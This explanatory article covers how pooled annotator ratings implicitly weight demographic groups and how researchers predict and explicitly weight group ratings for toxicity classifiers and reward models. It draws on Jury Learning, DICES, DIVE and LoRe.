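# Combining ratings from demographic groups with chosen weights

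## How pooled ratings already give some groups more say

Companies that run comment filters or chatbots pay raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers) to mark thousands of examples as harmful, offensive, helpful or poor, and then train software to reproduce their marks. Nearly all raters agree on some tasks, but they often disagree about harm and offence, and some of that disagreement correlates with their age, race, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

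Since 2022, some researchers have tried to address such disagreement openly with methods that predict how each demographic group would rate an output. The evaluator then chooses how much weight to give each group's predicted rating. The usual way of merging ratings is not neutral, because it also gives some groups more weight than others. Those weights depend on who happened to take the rating job, and developers seldom state them.

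### From many ratings to one label

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe the typical procedure. A developer pays several raters to label each example, merges their answers by majority vote into a single "ground truth", and trains a model on the result. The merged answer is a pooled label, which combines all raters' answers without regard to group. Majority vote is the most common way to pool answers. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, also list averaging and adjudication, in which an expert (often one of the study's authors) settles the contested cases. They add that most published datasets contain only the pooled labels, so later users cannot find out who disagreed with them.

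Developers train two kinds of model on such data. A classifier takes a piece of text and returns a category or a probability, such as "toxic, 0.9". A reward model gives a score to a chatbot's reply, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score well. For reward models the raters usually compare instead of grading: they see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training then looks for a score r such that the gap between two replies' scores predicts how often raters prefer the first:

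P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Raters should split evenly between two replies with equal scores, and about 88% of them should prefer the higher-scoring reply when the gap is 2. The formula doesn't include who made each comparison, so it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raters who misread the task, raters who interpret a vague policy differently, and raters who hold different views of what harm is. A majority vote treats them all the same way. It improves the label when it overrules someone who clicked the wrong button, but not necessarily when it overrules someone who understood the question and gave a considered answer.

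### Why the largest group counts for most

Suppose one group supplies 70% of the raters, and five raters picked at random judge each item. Members of that group will then hold at least three of the five places on about 84% of items. Wherever those members agree among themselves, the other raters' answers have no effect on the label. A minority with 30% of the raters therefore has less than 30% of the influence, unless the majority splits. (It usually does split to some extent, since people who share a demographic description rarely vote as a bloc.)

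Prabhakaran and his co-authors looked for this effect in existing data by measuring how well each rater agreed with the majority label. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters, about a third agreed very poorly with the majority label. White raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant gap, while differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap was small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26, five times the gap. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, raise the same concern about datasets for detecting sexism and discuss how models trained on the pooled labels can amplify the skew.

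An obvious remedy is to skip the vote and train on every individual rating. This keeps the dissenting answers in the data, but the model must still return one number per item, and training pushes that number towards wherever most of the ratings lie. For the common case of training by least squares, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the result converges to the average over all raters. The reason takes two lines. Let s_g be group g's share of the raters and m_g its mean rating of some item. If the model outputs v, its average squared error on that item is

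Σ s_g (v − m_g)² + (the spread of ratings within groups, which v cannot change)

and the value of v that makes this smallest is v = Σ s_g m_g. Training has multiplied each group's mean by that group's share of the raters. Those shares are the implicit weights.

When ratings are averaged, a group with 10% of the ratings moves the score by 10% of the gap between its average rating and everyone else's, whereas a majority vote might ignore the group completely. But if the developer then uses a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or a no, the group's ratings may again have no effect, because the result depends only on which side of the cut-off the score falls.

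Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that a reward model fitted to comparisons with the formula above ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another candidate reply. That probability is itself an average over raters, so each group again counts in proportion to its share. But comparisons don't record how much raters cared. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, whose customers lean towards high-income families. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The comparisons don't register that this helps the majority slightly and harms the students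 who needed the grant a great deal.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model, which discards the size of the minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. Researchers have since audited finished reward models to see whose opinions they favour.

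### Who rated the comments: the 74% figure

The dataset behind *Jury Learning* gives a concrete example of implicit weights, because it records who the raters were. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" (0) to "extremely toxic" (4), and five people rated every comment. The researchers combined the five ratings by taking the median. This amounts to a majority vote on whether a comment is toxic at all, since the median reaches 1 only when at least three of the five raters gave a 1 or more.

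All five raters gave the same answer on only 15% of the 107,620 comments. Gordon and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as "toxic", and by that measure raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. Raters would probably disagree less about ordinary online comments, because Kumar and colleagues picked more comments from the range where a pilot study had found the most disagreement.

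Gordon and colleagues then asked what jury a developer implicitly uses when training on this dataset in the ordinary way. For each comment, they computed the share of raters who belonged to a given group, then averaged those shares over all comments. The resulting "implicit jury" was 74% White. Kumar and colleagues report that 71% of participants were White and non-Hispanic, but that figure counts each person once rather than averaging over comments. Whether 74% is too high depends on the population one has in mind, but in any case it resulted from who signed up rather than from anyone's decision.

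The effect of such a weight depends on how far apart the groups' ratings are, and in this dataset race divided raters less than LGBTQ+ identity or the importance of religion did. Kumar and colleagues found that, with other traits held constant, belonging to a racial or ethnic minority raised the odds of calling a random comment toxic by a factor of 1.13. The factor was 1.64 for LGBTQ+ raters and 1.84 for people who called religion very important, compared with those who called it unimportant.

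Treating minorities as a single category can hide differences between them, though. When an ordinary classifier that Gordon and colleagues trained on the dataset predicted individual Black raters' answers, it was off by an average of 1.12 points on the 0-to-4 scale. The average error was 0.87 for White raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, the smaller of the two minorities. So how badly pooling serves a group doesn't depend only on the group's size. Groups that are both small and different from the majority lose the most, while small groups whose answers resemble the majority's lose little.

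### What happens to a good score when dissenters count: 0.95 and 0.73

Pooling affects testing as well as training, since developers usually check a classifier against pooled labels too. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines how the reported scores change when each rater's own opinion is the standard. Its toxicity data came from a different source, 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit with four to ten raters per comment.

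The usual measure on that task is ROC AUC. A classifier gives every comment a score, and the operator chooses a cut-off above which a comment counts as toxic. Lowering the cut-off catches more toxic comments but also flags more innocent ones. The ROC curve plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of innocent comments flagged at every possible cut-off, and AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked toxic comment scores higher than a randomly picked innocent one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and a score of 1 means the classifier ranks every toxic comment above every innocent one.

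The best published model scored 0.95 against pooled labels. To compare predictions with individual raters' opinions instead, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues first allowed for carelessness. Some raters had judged the same comment twice, and the researchers used how often they contradicted themselves to estimate that about 12% of answers differ from the one the rater would usually give. After removing that noise, they tested a hypothetical classifier that always returns the majority's label. It would score perfectly against pooled labels, but it scored only 0.73 against individual raters' stable opinions.

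The drop from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore compares a real model's ordinary score with what the researchers treat as an upper limit for any model. They also scored one real model both ways, and its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. After they removed the noise, the majority label matched only 49% of the remaining individual "toxic" verdicts.

The size of the drop depends on the correction for noise. A second way of estimating it gave 0.81, and no correction gave 0.70. The same imaginary classifier still reached 99.7% accuracy on a task with little real disagreement (deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses), so the method does not produce a large drop on every task. The calculation shows that pooled labels leave out a lot of settled opinion, but it does not show which groups hold that opinion, because it counts dissenting individuals without sorting them by group.

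### Writing the weights down

For decades, the standard way to handle disagreement was to assume that each item had one hidden true label and treat departures from it as rater error. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace this approach to a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. By 2021, several researchers had moved away from that assumption. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz urged dataset makers to release every rater's answers, along with background information where they responsibly could. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), the same three modelled each rater separately. They also warned that then weighting the raters to better predict the majority label could marginalise minority views even more than a plain vote does.

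*Jury Learning* followed in 2022 and handed the choice of weights to the user. Its model predicts individual raters' answers, and the user fills a jury, meaning a fixed number of simulated raters (twelve by default) drawn from groups in whatever proportions he or she sets. One of its formulas gives the jury's average: multiply each group's predicted rating by its number of seats, add up, and divide by the size of the jury. Replacing seats with fractions gives the general form:

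v(x) = Σ w_g ŷ_g(x)

Here x is the output being rated, and the group prediction ŷ_g(x) is a model's estimate of the average rating members of group g would give it. The group weight w_g is the share of the combined rating v(x) that the evaluator assigns to group g, and the weights sum to one.

To use the formula, an evaluator has to choose which groups to include, what weight to give each one, and how to combine their ratings. The version above takes a weighted mean, but the evaluator could instead use the same predictions in a weighted majority vote, or go by the rating of the worst-off group. A developer who pools all the ratings and averages them makes all three choices at once, with w_g equal to each group's share of the raters.

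An invented example shows the arithmetic. Raters judge a chatbot's reply on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4, and a mean of 1 or more counts as harmful. They belong to three groups:

| Group | Mean rating | Share of the group rating it 1 or more | Share of the raters | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 35% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 1.4 | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 2.0 | 80% | 10% | 15% |

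Averaging all the ratings without regard to group gives

0.70 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.10 × 2.0 = 0.49 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.97

The pooled mean is just below 1, so the reply counts as not harmful, although two of the three groups rate it above 1.

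## Choosing the groups and collecting their ratings

The example above assumed that groups A, B and C were already defined. In practice, the evaluator has to decide whether to group raters by race, age, religion, country, a combination of these, or something that isn't demographic. The choice depends on which attributes divide opinion about the outputs, who should have a say, and what information the data include about the raters.

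### Which attributes divide opinion

An attribute that matters for one kind of rating may not matter for another. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each grade five of a language model's replies to prompts about gender. They graded the replies on toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. Men found the replies less toxic than women did, while age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to that rating. Only age mattered for helpfulness, with people in their fifties giving lower marks than those aged 30 or under. Only politics and ethnicity mattered for emotional awareness.

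Whether groups rate differently also depends on what they are rating. Kumar and colleagues found no significant gender difference in how people rated the toxicity of online comments, perhaps because their comments covered many subjects, whereas Ali and colleagues used only prompts about gender. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic attributes don't consistently explain why raters disagree on tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

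Personal experience can divide raters more than some demographic attributes do. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, people who had been targets of toxic content online had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, a larger effect than that of belonging to a racial minority. People who had witnessed such content had lower odds (0.78 times). An evaluator could therefore treat people with experience of harassment as a group. (Participants answered these questions after the rating task, so the comments they had just read may have coloured their answers.)

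Significance tests are a risky way to pick groups, because they detect differences more easily in large groups than in small ones. In the same survey, nonbinary raters had about 29% lower odds than men of calling a comment toxic, and political independents had about 10% lower odds than liberals. Only the difference for independents was statistically significant. Independents made up 27% of the sample and nonbinary people 1%. An evaluator who included only groups with statistically significant differences would tend to leave out the smallest groups.

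A group may also deserve inclusion, whatever its average rating, because its members understand a harm or suffer it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed than the general public about transphobic comments, and that a toxicity jury might centrally feature women and Black people because they are common targets of online harassment. A survey of ratings can't settle whether to include a group for these reasons.

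The evaluator can use an attribute only if the dataset records it for every rater. Gordon and colleagues point out that a short survey at the start of the job is enough to collect this information. But Xu and Jurgens report that few public datasets that preserve individual ratings include information about the raters' identity.

### How splitting a group can reverse the verdict

Suppose the evaluator in the example gives every group the same weight, on the view that a group shouldn't count for more because it is larger. The combined rating is (0.7 + 1.4 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.37, so the reply counts as harmful. A colleague then suggests taking age into account and splits group A into five age bands. Every band turns out to average 0.7, so the split has revealed no disagreement within A. But there are now seven groups, and the combined rating is

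(5 × 0.7 + 1.4 + 2.0) / 7 = 6.9 / 7 = 0.99

Splitting A into five age bands raised the combined weight of its members from 1/3 to 5/7, so the reply no longer counts as harmful, although nobody changed a rating. With k age bands the result is (0.7k + 3.4) / (k + 2), which is above 1 with four bands and below 1 with five.

Merging groups has a similar effect. If the evaluator combines B and C into a single "minority" group, that group's average rating is 1.6, because B has twice as many raters as C. Equal weights for A and the merged group then give 1.15 instead of 1.37. "Equal group weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the groups, and that person can change the verdict while keeping the weights equal.

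One safeguard is to fix the weights of the broad groups first and then divide each group's weight among its subgroups in proportion to their size. If A's five age bands are equally large, each then gets a fifth of A's original third, and the result returns to 1.37. Population weights do this automatically. With any other weights, the evaluator still has to decide which attribute comes first, because starting from age and dividing each band by A, B and C would generally give a different result.

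### Many items or many raters

With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means covering fewer items. Kumar and colleagues chose to cover many items, and settled on five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78% of those comments, the share of raters who found the comment at least moderately toxic was already close to its final value after five ratings. But the pilot tested the average over all raters, and five ratings provide much less information about any one group. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the participants, so if raters were assigned to comments at random, about 42% of comments had no LGBTQ+ rater at all (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42). An evaluator needs a model to estimate what LGBTQ+ people would have thought of those comments.

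In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and asked an unusually large number of raters whether the chatbot's last reply was safe. For the smaller of their two sets, called DICES-350, each of 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. They had aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age ranges with four racial or ethnic categories. The other set, DICES-990, has more conversations and includes raters from both India and the United States.

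*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset built from 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Its 637 raters belong to 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each image has about 32 ratings, so a group such as Black women aged 18 to 27 contributes about one rating per image. Groups can therefore be compared across the whole set, but one rating is too few to establish what a group thinks of a particular image.

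Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released a fourth dataset, PRISM, in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. The participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM covers what people want to talk about. But since different people rated different conversations, a gap between two groups' scores may come from their choice of topics rather than their standards.

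| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, by Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments | 17,280 | 5 | Gender, age, race, LGBTQ+ identity, religion, politics, education, parenthood |
| DICES-350, by Aroyo and colleagues | 350 conversations | 123 (104 kept) | 104 | Gender, age, race |
| DICES-990, by Aroyo and colleagues | 990 conversations | 173 (160 kept) | 60–70 | Country, gender, age, race |
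| DIVE, by Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 images with prompts | 637 | About 32 | Gender, age, ethnicity |
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | 1 | Gender, age, ethnicity, religion, education, country |

Even when recruitment is balanced, a plain average implicitly weights each group by its share of the ratings. White raters get 24% of the weight in DICES-350 and about a fifth in DIVE, whereas 71% of Kumar and colleagues' participants were White and non-Hispanic. The two newer datasets were balanced so that groups could be compared reliably, not because of a view about how much each group should count. Recruitment also doesn't always go to plan. In DICES-350, 47% of the remaining raters were in the youngest of the three age ranges.

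DICES and DIVE, like Kumar and colleagues' study, favoured contested or provocative material. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which a panel of trained safety raters had disagreed. So groups would probably differ less in their ratings of everyday outputs.

### Differences between groups in DICES and DIVE

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both DICES sets together. It opens with a conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there afterwards. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

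The researchers chose that example to illustrate their point, and the racial divide was much less clear across all 1,340 conversations. With gender, age and education held constant, ratings varied little by race alone. The differences were larger when the researchers combined race with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely to (an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men). A designer who used race and gender only as separate attributes would miss these differences.

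However, the models include no term for country, even though raters in both India and the United States took part, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect where they live. Adding the intersectional terms also hardly improved the models' predictions. The paper is inconsistent about age, too. According to its results section, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to its discussion, younger raters chose "unsafe" more often.

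In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. They estimated how often a member of one group would give a higher score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference. For the raters' own reactions, the figure was 0.57 for Black compared with White raters, 0.55 for women compared with men, and only 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest age range. The figures for race and gender fell to 0.53 and 0.52 when the question was about other people, so an evaluator who wants to find out how groups differ should ask people for their own reactions.

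Rastogi and colleagues also measured whether members of a group agreed more with one another than with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group by agreement between the group and everyone else, so a ratio above 1 indicates a shared point of view. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest raters overall, but 1.39 for the youngest Black raters, 1.30 for Black raters in the middle age range and 1.06 for the oldest Black raters. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the results for Black raters overall and the two younger Black groups were statistically significant. Combining age and gender added little. Members of a group with a high ratio can still disagree a lot, since agreement across all raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

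To see whether such differences would change decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from the rest, then compared the two panels' verdicts. Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that the other panel usually passed. That is about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category, which come from a collection chosen for disagreement.

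Diverse raters can be more lenient or stricter than professionals. In DICES-350, the safety expert called a conversation unsafe while the majority of raters called it safe in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. In DIVE, the trained safety raters passed many images that the diverse raters considered harmful, especially for bias.

### When a group has only ten raters

Group C supplies 10% of the raters in the running example. If 100 people rate the reply, C's average of 2.0 comes from ten of them. Suppose their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3. The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically stray if the evaluator recruited a different ten, is

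1.3 / √10 ≈ 0.41

A 95% interval for C's true average then runs from about 1.1 to 2.9. C's error adds 0.04 to the uncertainty of the combined rating at a weight of 10%, and 0.14 at a weight of one third. Raising a small group's weight also gives more influence to the few people who happen to represent it.

Intersectional groups make the problem worse. Dividing C's ten raters by two genders and three age ranges leaves one or two raters in each of six cells, and a single rating can't show how much opinion varies within a cell. Having the same ten people rate a thousand replies doesn't solve this, because if three of them are unusually strict, their strictness affects the ratings of every reply.

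The most direct remedy is to oversample, or recruit more members of a small group than its share of the population would supply. Bringing C's standard error down to 0.2 takes about 42 raters. Ordinary recruitment would need 420 people to find them, while targeted recruitment needs only 32 more people from C. At $22.50 each, the rate Rastogi and colleagues paid, those 32 would cost $720 before fees. The evaluator doesn't have to give an oversampled group more weight, but anyone who later pools the ratings without regard to group will accidentally give it more.

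When too few people can be recruited, a designer can merge groups. Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with one who chose "other" and two who declined to state their race. They estimated that this group was 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give an answer other than "safe", but that figure doesn't describe any real community. Gordon and colleagues are stricter, and their interface rejects any group with too few raters to fill the jury and prompts the user to collect more data.

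A third option is to let small groups borrow strength from the rest of the data. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and Xu and Jurgens report that it is common in models of individual raters. Applied to groups, a simple version is

estimate = λ × (group mean) + (1 − λ) × (overall mean), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here n is the number of raters in the group, s is the standard deviation of their ratings, and τ is the standard deviation of the true group means around the overall mean. If τ is 0.5 and the overall mean is 0.97, λ for group C is 0.60 and the group's estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.58. With 100 raters, it would fall only to 1.93. Partial pooling reduces the typical error over many groups, but it moves the estimate for a small group with unusual views towards the overall mean, and such groups are often the reason for using group weights.

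Statistical modelling can't make up for a very small sample either. Homan and colleagues used models that gave every rater and conversation a separate baseline, but their data included only ten Indigenous raters. They estimated that the odds of reporting unsafe content were 3.12 times as high for Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education as for White raters. The 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also consistent with no difference.

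### Recording sensitive attributes

All these comparisons rely on what raters disclose about themselves. Aroyo and colleagues used an optional survey after the rating task, in which people could tick several racial or ethnic groups, describe their gender in their own words or choose "prefer not to answer". Their analysis used far fewer categories than the survey offered. Weights also can't represent people whom the sample leaves out. Rastogi and colleagues, for example, limited DIVE to men and women because they could not recruit equal numbers of other genders for every combination of age and ethnicity.

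Finer categories describe people better but also make them easier to identify. The 104 raters in DICES-350 fall into 30 possible combinations of gender, age range and race, so on average three or four people share a description. Someone who knows that an acquaintance took part could narrow the public records down to a handful of raters and see how each one rated hundreds of conversations about race, politics and medicine. Homan and colleagues merged their smallest categories partly for this reason. A publisher could instead release only group averages, but then nobody could use the data to model individual raters, as jury learning does.

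The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats age and gender as ordinary personal data, but racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation are special categories. Organisations may not process special-category data unless an exception applies, and for a rating survey the obvious exception is explicit consent. Consent has to be freely given, which is harder to show when the organisation asking for it also pays the rater. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also allowed developers of high-risk systems to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Act was amended in July 2026, and anyone relying on that permission now has to follow the amended version.

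Some raters will decline to give demographic information if they are allowed to. In Homan and colleagues' study, 44 of about 250 raters did not report their race. A pooled average would count their ratings like anyone else's, but a scheme that weights racial groups has no group for them, and dropping them means counting only raters who disclose their race. The evaluator can avoid this by treating them as a separate group, but must then choose a weight for it.

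## Predicting how each group would rate an output

In the running example, the averages of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.0 came from people who had rated that reply. A chatbot writes far more replies than people could rate, so an evaluator usually has to predict how each group would rate a new one. If people have rated similar outputs, a model can learn from their ratings. Otherwise, some researchers ask a language model to answer as members of each group might.

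### Learning from past ratings

Gordon and colleagues approached the problem the way film recommendation services do. These services use your ratings of other films, and the ratings of people with similar taste, to predict whether you will like a film. They can usually also use other viewers' ratings of that film. But a comment filter must judge each new comment before anybody has rated it, so its predictions depend on the comment's text.

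Their model uses one kind of embedding for the text, another for the rater's groups and a third for the individual rater. An embedding is a list of numbers that training adjusts until similar things have similar lists.

- The text embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model that had already learned from English tweets. With it, the model can compare a new comment with comments that people have rated.
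- Each group has an embedding that all its members share. Training sets it using all of their ratings, which helps because most people rated only 20 comments.
- Each rater also has a personal embedding, which captures how he or she differs from others in the same groups.

The model joins these lists end to end and feeds them into a Deep & Cross Network, a design that *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) introduced for predicting which advertisements people will click. The network multiplies inputs together as well as adding them. Suppose t measures how strongly a comment attacks religion, and r is 1 for religious raters and 0 for everyone else. A model that only adds inputs could raise its predictions for religious raters only by the same amount on every comment, even those unrelated to religion. The product t × r is above zero only when a religious rater reads an attack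 on religion, so a model that includes it can raise just those predictions.

The network's cross layers form these products. In a later version of the design, which *Feature Interaction Fusion Self-Distillation Network For CTR Prediction* (2024) describes, each layer computes

c₍ₗ₊₁₎ = c₀ ⊙ (W cₗ + b) + cₗ

Here c₀ is the original list of inputs, cₗ is the list after l layers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. Training sets W and b. If c₀ = (t, r), the first entry after one layer is

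t × (w₁t + w₂r + b₁) + t

which contains the product t × r with a weight of w₂. Each further layer multiplies by the original inputs once more, so Gordon and colleagues' three layers can form products of up to four inputs. One product could combine the text with both race and gender, for example. (The real inputs are entries in the embeddings, which don't have such tidy meanings.) Next to the cross layers, the network has ordinary neural-network layers for patterns that products miss. A final layer turns the results into one predicted rating.

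Each training example is one person's rating of one comment, and training adjusts the model to reduce its squared error. Gordon and colleagues first tuned BERTweet on Jigsaw's toxicity data, then trained all the parts together for two passes through their own data. They then froze BERTweet, because models like it soon start to memorise their training data, and trained the other parts for another eight passes.

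To predict a group's rating of a new comment x, an evaluator can run the model once for each of the group's n_g members and average the results:

ŷ_g(x) = (1 / n_g) Σ f(x, j), summed over every member j of group g

Gordon and colleagues' system draws 100 juries at random from the groups the user specifies, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of the 100 averages. Bad predictions for a few raters have little effect on the median, but an error in the predictions for most raters carries over to it.

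### How much groups and individuals each contributed

The researchers tested the model on 5,000 comments that were not in its training data, with 24,545 ratings. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the 0-to-4 scale. A standard classifier given no information about the raters had an error of 0.90. The researchers' model had an error of 0.81 when given only the raters' groups, and 0.61 when also given each rater's identity.

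So about two thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. The comparison doesn't include a model with individual embeddings but no group embeddings, so it can't show how much the groups still contribute once the model knows the person. (Other researchers dispute whether demographic information helps much at all.)

The improvement was largest for Black raters:

| Raters | Number in the test set | Error of the standard classifier | Error of the full model |
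|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The gap between Black and Asian raters shrank from 0.29 to 0.03. Content moderators also designed juries with a far higher proportion of minorities than the dataset has. For those jurors, the full model's average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

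Modelling individuals probably helps partly because some people are stricter than others. Gordon and colleagues mention that Kumar and colleagues had already made a standard toxicity model much more accurate for individuals by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater. Twenty ratings are enough to get a rough idea of someone's strictness, even if they reveal little about which comments that person finds especially offensive.

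For group weights, errors in predicting individuals' ratings matter only if averaging doesn't cancel them out. Gordon and colleagues had 550 comments with ten ratings each, so they treated each set of ten raters as a jury and predicted its average rating. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the model's errors for the ten raters had been independent, averaging would have cut an error of 0.61 per rater to about 0.61 / √10 = 0.19. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that all ten predictions share some errors that a larger jury wouldn't remove, such as those from misreading a joke or a slur.

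### Why predict individuals when the evaluator wants groups

A model could predict one rating per group instead of one per individual. Gordon and colleagues decided against this because a single rating hides how much a group's members disagree, which can lead to the ecological fallacy of inferring what a person thinks from their group's average. Group C in the running example has an average of 2.0, and 80% of its members rate the reply 1 or more. Another group could have the same average with half its members rating the reply 0 and half rating it 4, so that only 50% rate it 1 or more. The two groups would count the same in a weighted mean but not in a vote.

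Predicting each person's rating also lets the evaluator change the groups after training. The evaluator can average the same predictions by race, by religion or by whether people have been harassed online.

The predictions still understate disagreement because training on squared error favours averages here too. If someone is equally likely to answer 0 or 4, the model predicts 2. The share of predicted ratings above a threshold may therefore differ from the share of real ratings above it.

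A more serious risk for small groups is that the model borrows too much from other people, as can happen with partial pooling. Each person gives so few ratings that the model has to fill the gaps with the answers of raters who seem similar. Gordon and colleagues warn that this can erase unusual perspectives, especially those of intersectional groups, and give practitioners false confidence that they have included those perspectives. The test set had only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for instance. If the model mostly predicts their ratings from those of other Hispanic people, other men and other conservatives, an evaluator who raises the men's weight is really giving more influence to those other people. The table above shows no sign of this for Hispanic raters as a whole, who were the smallest of the four racial groups and had the lowest error.

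Some borrowing of information across raters or groups is unavoidable. Xu and Jurgens explain that models with a separate output for each rater, like the one in *Dealing with Disagreements*, scale poorly to thousands of raters with few ratings each, and that embeddings handle such data better. They also describe a more recent model, DEM-MoE, which divides the work among several sub-networks to capture differences between intersectional groups.

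### Reward models with a few shared components

Researchers have adapted reward models, which usually learn from comparisons, to individuals in a similar way. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train a model that gives each reply several scores instead of one. Everyone shares these component scores, and each rater has a short list of weights that says how much each component counts for him or her:

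r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R₁(x, y) + w_i2 R₂(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y)

Here r_i(x, y) is rater i's score for reply y to prompt x, and B is the number of components. Each rater's component weights are at least zero and sum to one. The evaluator still has to choose the group weights separately. Training fits the components and all raters' component weights together to best predict which reply each rater preferred.

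Suppose there are two components, which happen to correspond to detail and brevity. One reply scores 2 for detail and 0 for brevity, and another scores 0.5 and 1. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores them 1.6 and 0.6. The gap of 1.0 means this rater should prefer the detailed reply about 73% of the time. For a second rater, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are 0.6 and 0.85, and the probability falls to 44%. Because each score is a weighted sum, a group's average score for a reply equals the score its members' average weights would give. A group made up of these two raters would have weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

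In practice nobody labels the components. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a similar model in which raters only have to rank pairs of replies and don't need to be able to explain their criteria.

To add a new rater, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that person's weights. With eight components, each person needs eight numbers, compared with 4,096 for a separate final layer in a typical reward model of eight billion parameters. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough to fit a new rater's weights, and proposes a system in which such personal reward models vote on a chatbot's replies. An evaluator who later recruits more members of a small group could therefore include them without retraining the whole model.

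However, the model can only represent new members' preferences if the existing components cover them. Training produces components that help predict the ratings of people already in the data. If a small group cares about something that hardly anyone else does, the model may have no component for it, and no choice of weights can represent that group.

The personal weights may also add little in practice. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested them by splitting each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. The test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a large international dataset of comparisons, who had typically made more than 200 comparisons each. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and the model with these weights predicted 67%. Setting all the personal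 deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared part.

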